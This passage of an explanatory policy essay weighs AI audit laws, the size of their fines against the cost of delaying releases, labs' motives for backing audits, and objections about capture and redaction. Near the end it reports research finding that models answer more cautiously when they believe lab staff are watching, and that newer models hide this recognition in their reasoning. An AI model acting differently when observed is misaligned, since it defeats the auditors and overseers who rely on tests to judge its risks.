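|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 11 minutes | $0.3 million |
| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 32 minutes | $0.9 million |
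| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting a year | $365 million | 0.7% | $110 million |
| EU fine of 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | 11 days | $450 million |
| Illustration: a 75-day delay to a new model | $1 billion | 7.5 days | $310 million |

The last column uses the earlier invented example, in which an extra month of testing cuts a lab's chance of failing an audit from 40% to 10%. It assumes that every failure brings the full penalty, which none of these laws guarantees. The extra month costs the lab $200 million, or $50 million if its rivals have to do the same testing.

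On those figures, the Illinois fine is far too small to make the testing worthwhile. A year of daily federal fines would make it worthwhile only if rivals had to test too. The EU fine would be large enough whether or not rivals had to test, though OpenAI's would be somewhat smaller in practice because the Commission uses the previous year's turnover.

The cost of delay is only an illustration, based on a new model adding 10% to OpenAI's revenue, or $13.7 million a day. The real figure could be much higher or lower, and some customers would only postpone their spending. But the cost of delay grows with a lab's revenue, as the EU fine does, while the American fines stay the same. A $3 million fine is about half an hour's revenue for OpenAI and about two days' revenue for a lab that earns $500 million a year.

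Even the fine of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order could be too low, since the model in the illustration earns more than that each day. Executives would probably be more concerned about the prison sentence of up to ten years for wilful violations.

### Why labs began to support audits

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits of the largest AI developers. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. An early version of SB 53 also required audits, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed in 2025.

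That year Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a national standard on transparency, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The standard would have required labs to publish more, but it would not have required anyone to check what they published. By June 2026 Anthropic also wanted outside review, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every frontier developer engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Amodei also wanted mandatory testing for the most serious risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

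OpenAI followed on 15 September, when its head of global affairs endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate of this kind. Two weeks later, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined both companies in promising outside audits, although a voluntary promise is much weaker than support for a law.

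OpenAI may have endorsed the audits because of an accident. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face about two months earlier, so it had good reason to want to look responsible. But the attack can't explain Anthropic's proposal, which came before it, in June. At the time, Amodei was worried about what the company's new Mythos model could do.

The labs may also want one federal law instead of several state ones. This motive fits OpenAI, which asked for federal rules in 2024 and now supports a bill that would override laws in three states. It fits Anthropic less well, since Amodei argued in 2025 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. It also doesn't explain why companies signed the accord, which overrides no laws, though they might have done so to make any law seem less urgent.

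A law would also bind a lab's rivals, unlike the lab's own pledges. A clean audit could help a lab defend itself against lawsuits, and might reassure investors and insurers. Duball reports that Anthropic's IPO prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

Labs that endorse audit laws may still be sincerely concerned about safety. A lab that wanted to be more careful but feared losing business if it acted alone would ask for a rule that also bound its rivals, but so would a lab that only wanted to keep smaller competitors busy with paperwork. Because failing an audit would have such small consequences, endorsing an audit law is weaker evidence of sincerity than supporting provisions that could hurt the lab, such as letting states set stricter rules or letting auditors hold back a release.

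OpenAI probably changed its position mainly because of the attack and the prospect of a single federal law. Anthropic's change had more to do with concern about its own models and the wish to bind rivals. Both judgements rest mainly on timing, so they could easily be wrong.

### What Amodei and Hassabis propose

In September Amodei suggested placing outside evaluators inside the labs, with access comparable to what a lab's own risk teams have and the right to publish their findings. In November he turned this into a proposal for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the proposal's five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

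*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the government should be able to block risky training, and suggests that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The 75-day delay in the illustration is the midpoint of that range. A wait that applies to every lab isn't a penalty for failing an audit. But if a lab could begin the next stage only after satisfying its evaluators, a bad finding would delay it, and that delay would probably hurt it more than the fines in any American law.

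The idea has few friends in power. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for frontier AI. It could fill a gap, since both the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act call for auditors to follow generally accepted methods, and AI safety has hardly any. Agreed standards would make it harder for a lab to dismiss a bad result as one auditor's opinion. But a standards body would need backing, as INPO had from a regulator and an insurer, before it could make the consequences of failing an audit more severe.

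### Objections and replies

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big labs want rules that shut out competitors. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern, since its IVO requirement would apply to a company only once it has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. But the largest companies could still shape the standards that everyone later has to meet.

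Auditors can be captured too. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, warns that embedded auditors will go to staff drinks and make friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Yet the General Electric engineers at Peach Bottom, who were also embedded outsiders, told the regulator about the sleeping operators when managers ignored their complaint. An embedded AI evaluator would also need somewhere outside the company to take complaints.

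Chiodo also objects that Anthropic would keep the right to redact evaluators' reports. Amodei answers that Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. That distinction is sensible, but Anthropic would apply it itself. The FRONTIER Act handles this better, because officials could read an IVO's full report and rule on whether a redaction was justified.

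There may also be too few auditors. Latham & Watkins say financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. One reply is that there are very few labs to audit. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), which discusses a different federal proposal, counts roughly five and argues that government assessors could be quicker to set up and more independent than a new private industry. The FRONTIER Act would instead let IVOs subcontract specialist work, and wouldn't require labs to hire an IVO until a year after the first suitable one got its licence. But if only two or three IVOs existed, officials might hesitate to close one, as they might with a Big Four accounting firm.

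The complaint about box-ticking applies most strongly to Illinois, where the auditor checks whether the lab followed its own rules. The required assessment of internal controls partly addresses this. IVOs would avoid the problem by judging whether the rules are any good, but they would face a harder one because nobody knows how to measure that reliably.

An IVO might have to decide whether a model's benefits outweigh a small chance that it helps someone start a pandemic. Competent experts could differ a hundredfold on that chance, and the model's behaviour in tests may not resolve the disagreement. Krywko reports that researchers at the non-profit Transluce found in August 2026 that models answer somewhat more cautiously when they believe they are talking to a lab's employee. The effect was small on average, but it is harder to detect in newer models because they no longer reveal in their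 reasoning that they have recognised the person.

An auditor could therefore certify more than it knows, and customers might rely on the certificate as KiK relied on its factory audits. Auditors can reduce this risk by limiting what they certify. They can establish whether a lab ran its tests, whether its safety staff could stop a release and whether its security works, even if they can't quantify the risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to describe the limits of each assessment, but they would still have to give an overall verdict.

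### Preparation already visible

If Apollo is right, labs should be changing now, before the first compulsory audit, and there are some signs that they are. Several labs expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which shows that they respond to legal duties, at least in what they write. Under the accord, six companies are also forming teams to monitor model safety and hiring auditors by the same date. They promised the White House both at once, so the teams aren't evidence that the prospect of an audit made anyone more careful.

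Latham & Watkins advises labs preparing for Illinois's audit law to look for auditors early and document who is responsible for safety. The law firm suggests, for example, appointing a chief AI safety officer, having the board oversee catastrophic risk and writing down how staff should escalate an incident. If a lab gave the safety officer real authority, the threat of failing an audit could start to create a safety norm. The firm also advises labs to plan how they will restrict auditors' note-taking and copying, which would protect secrets but could also make problems harder to document.

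A lab could also prepare for an audit by promising less in its framework. The leading labs have already weakened or dropped their promises to pause, but competition is a more likely reason than audits, since several of those changes came before Illinois passed its law.
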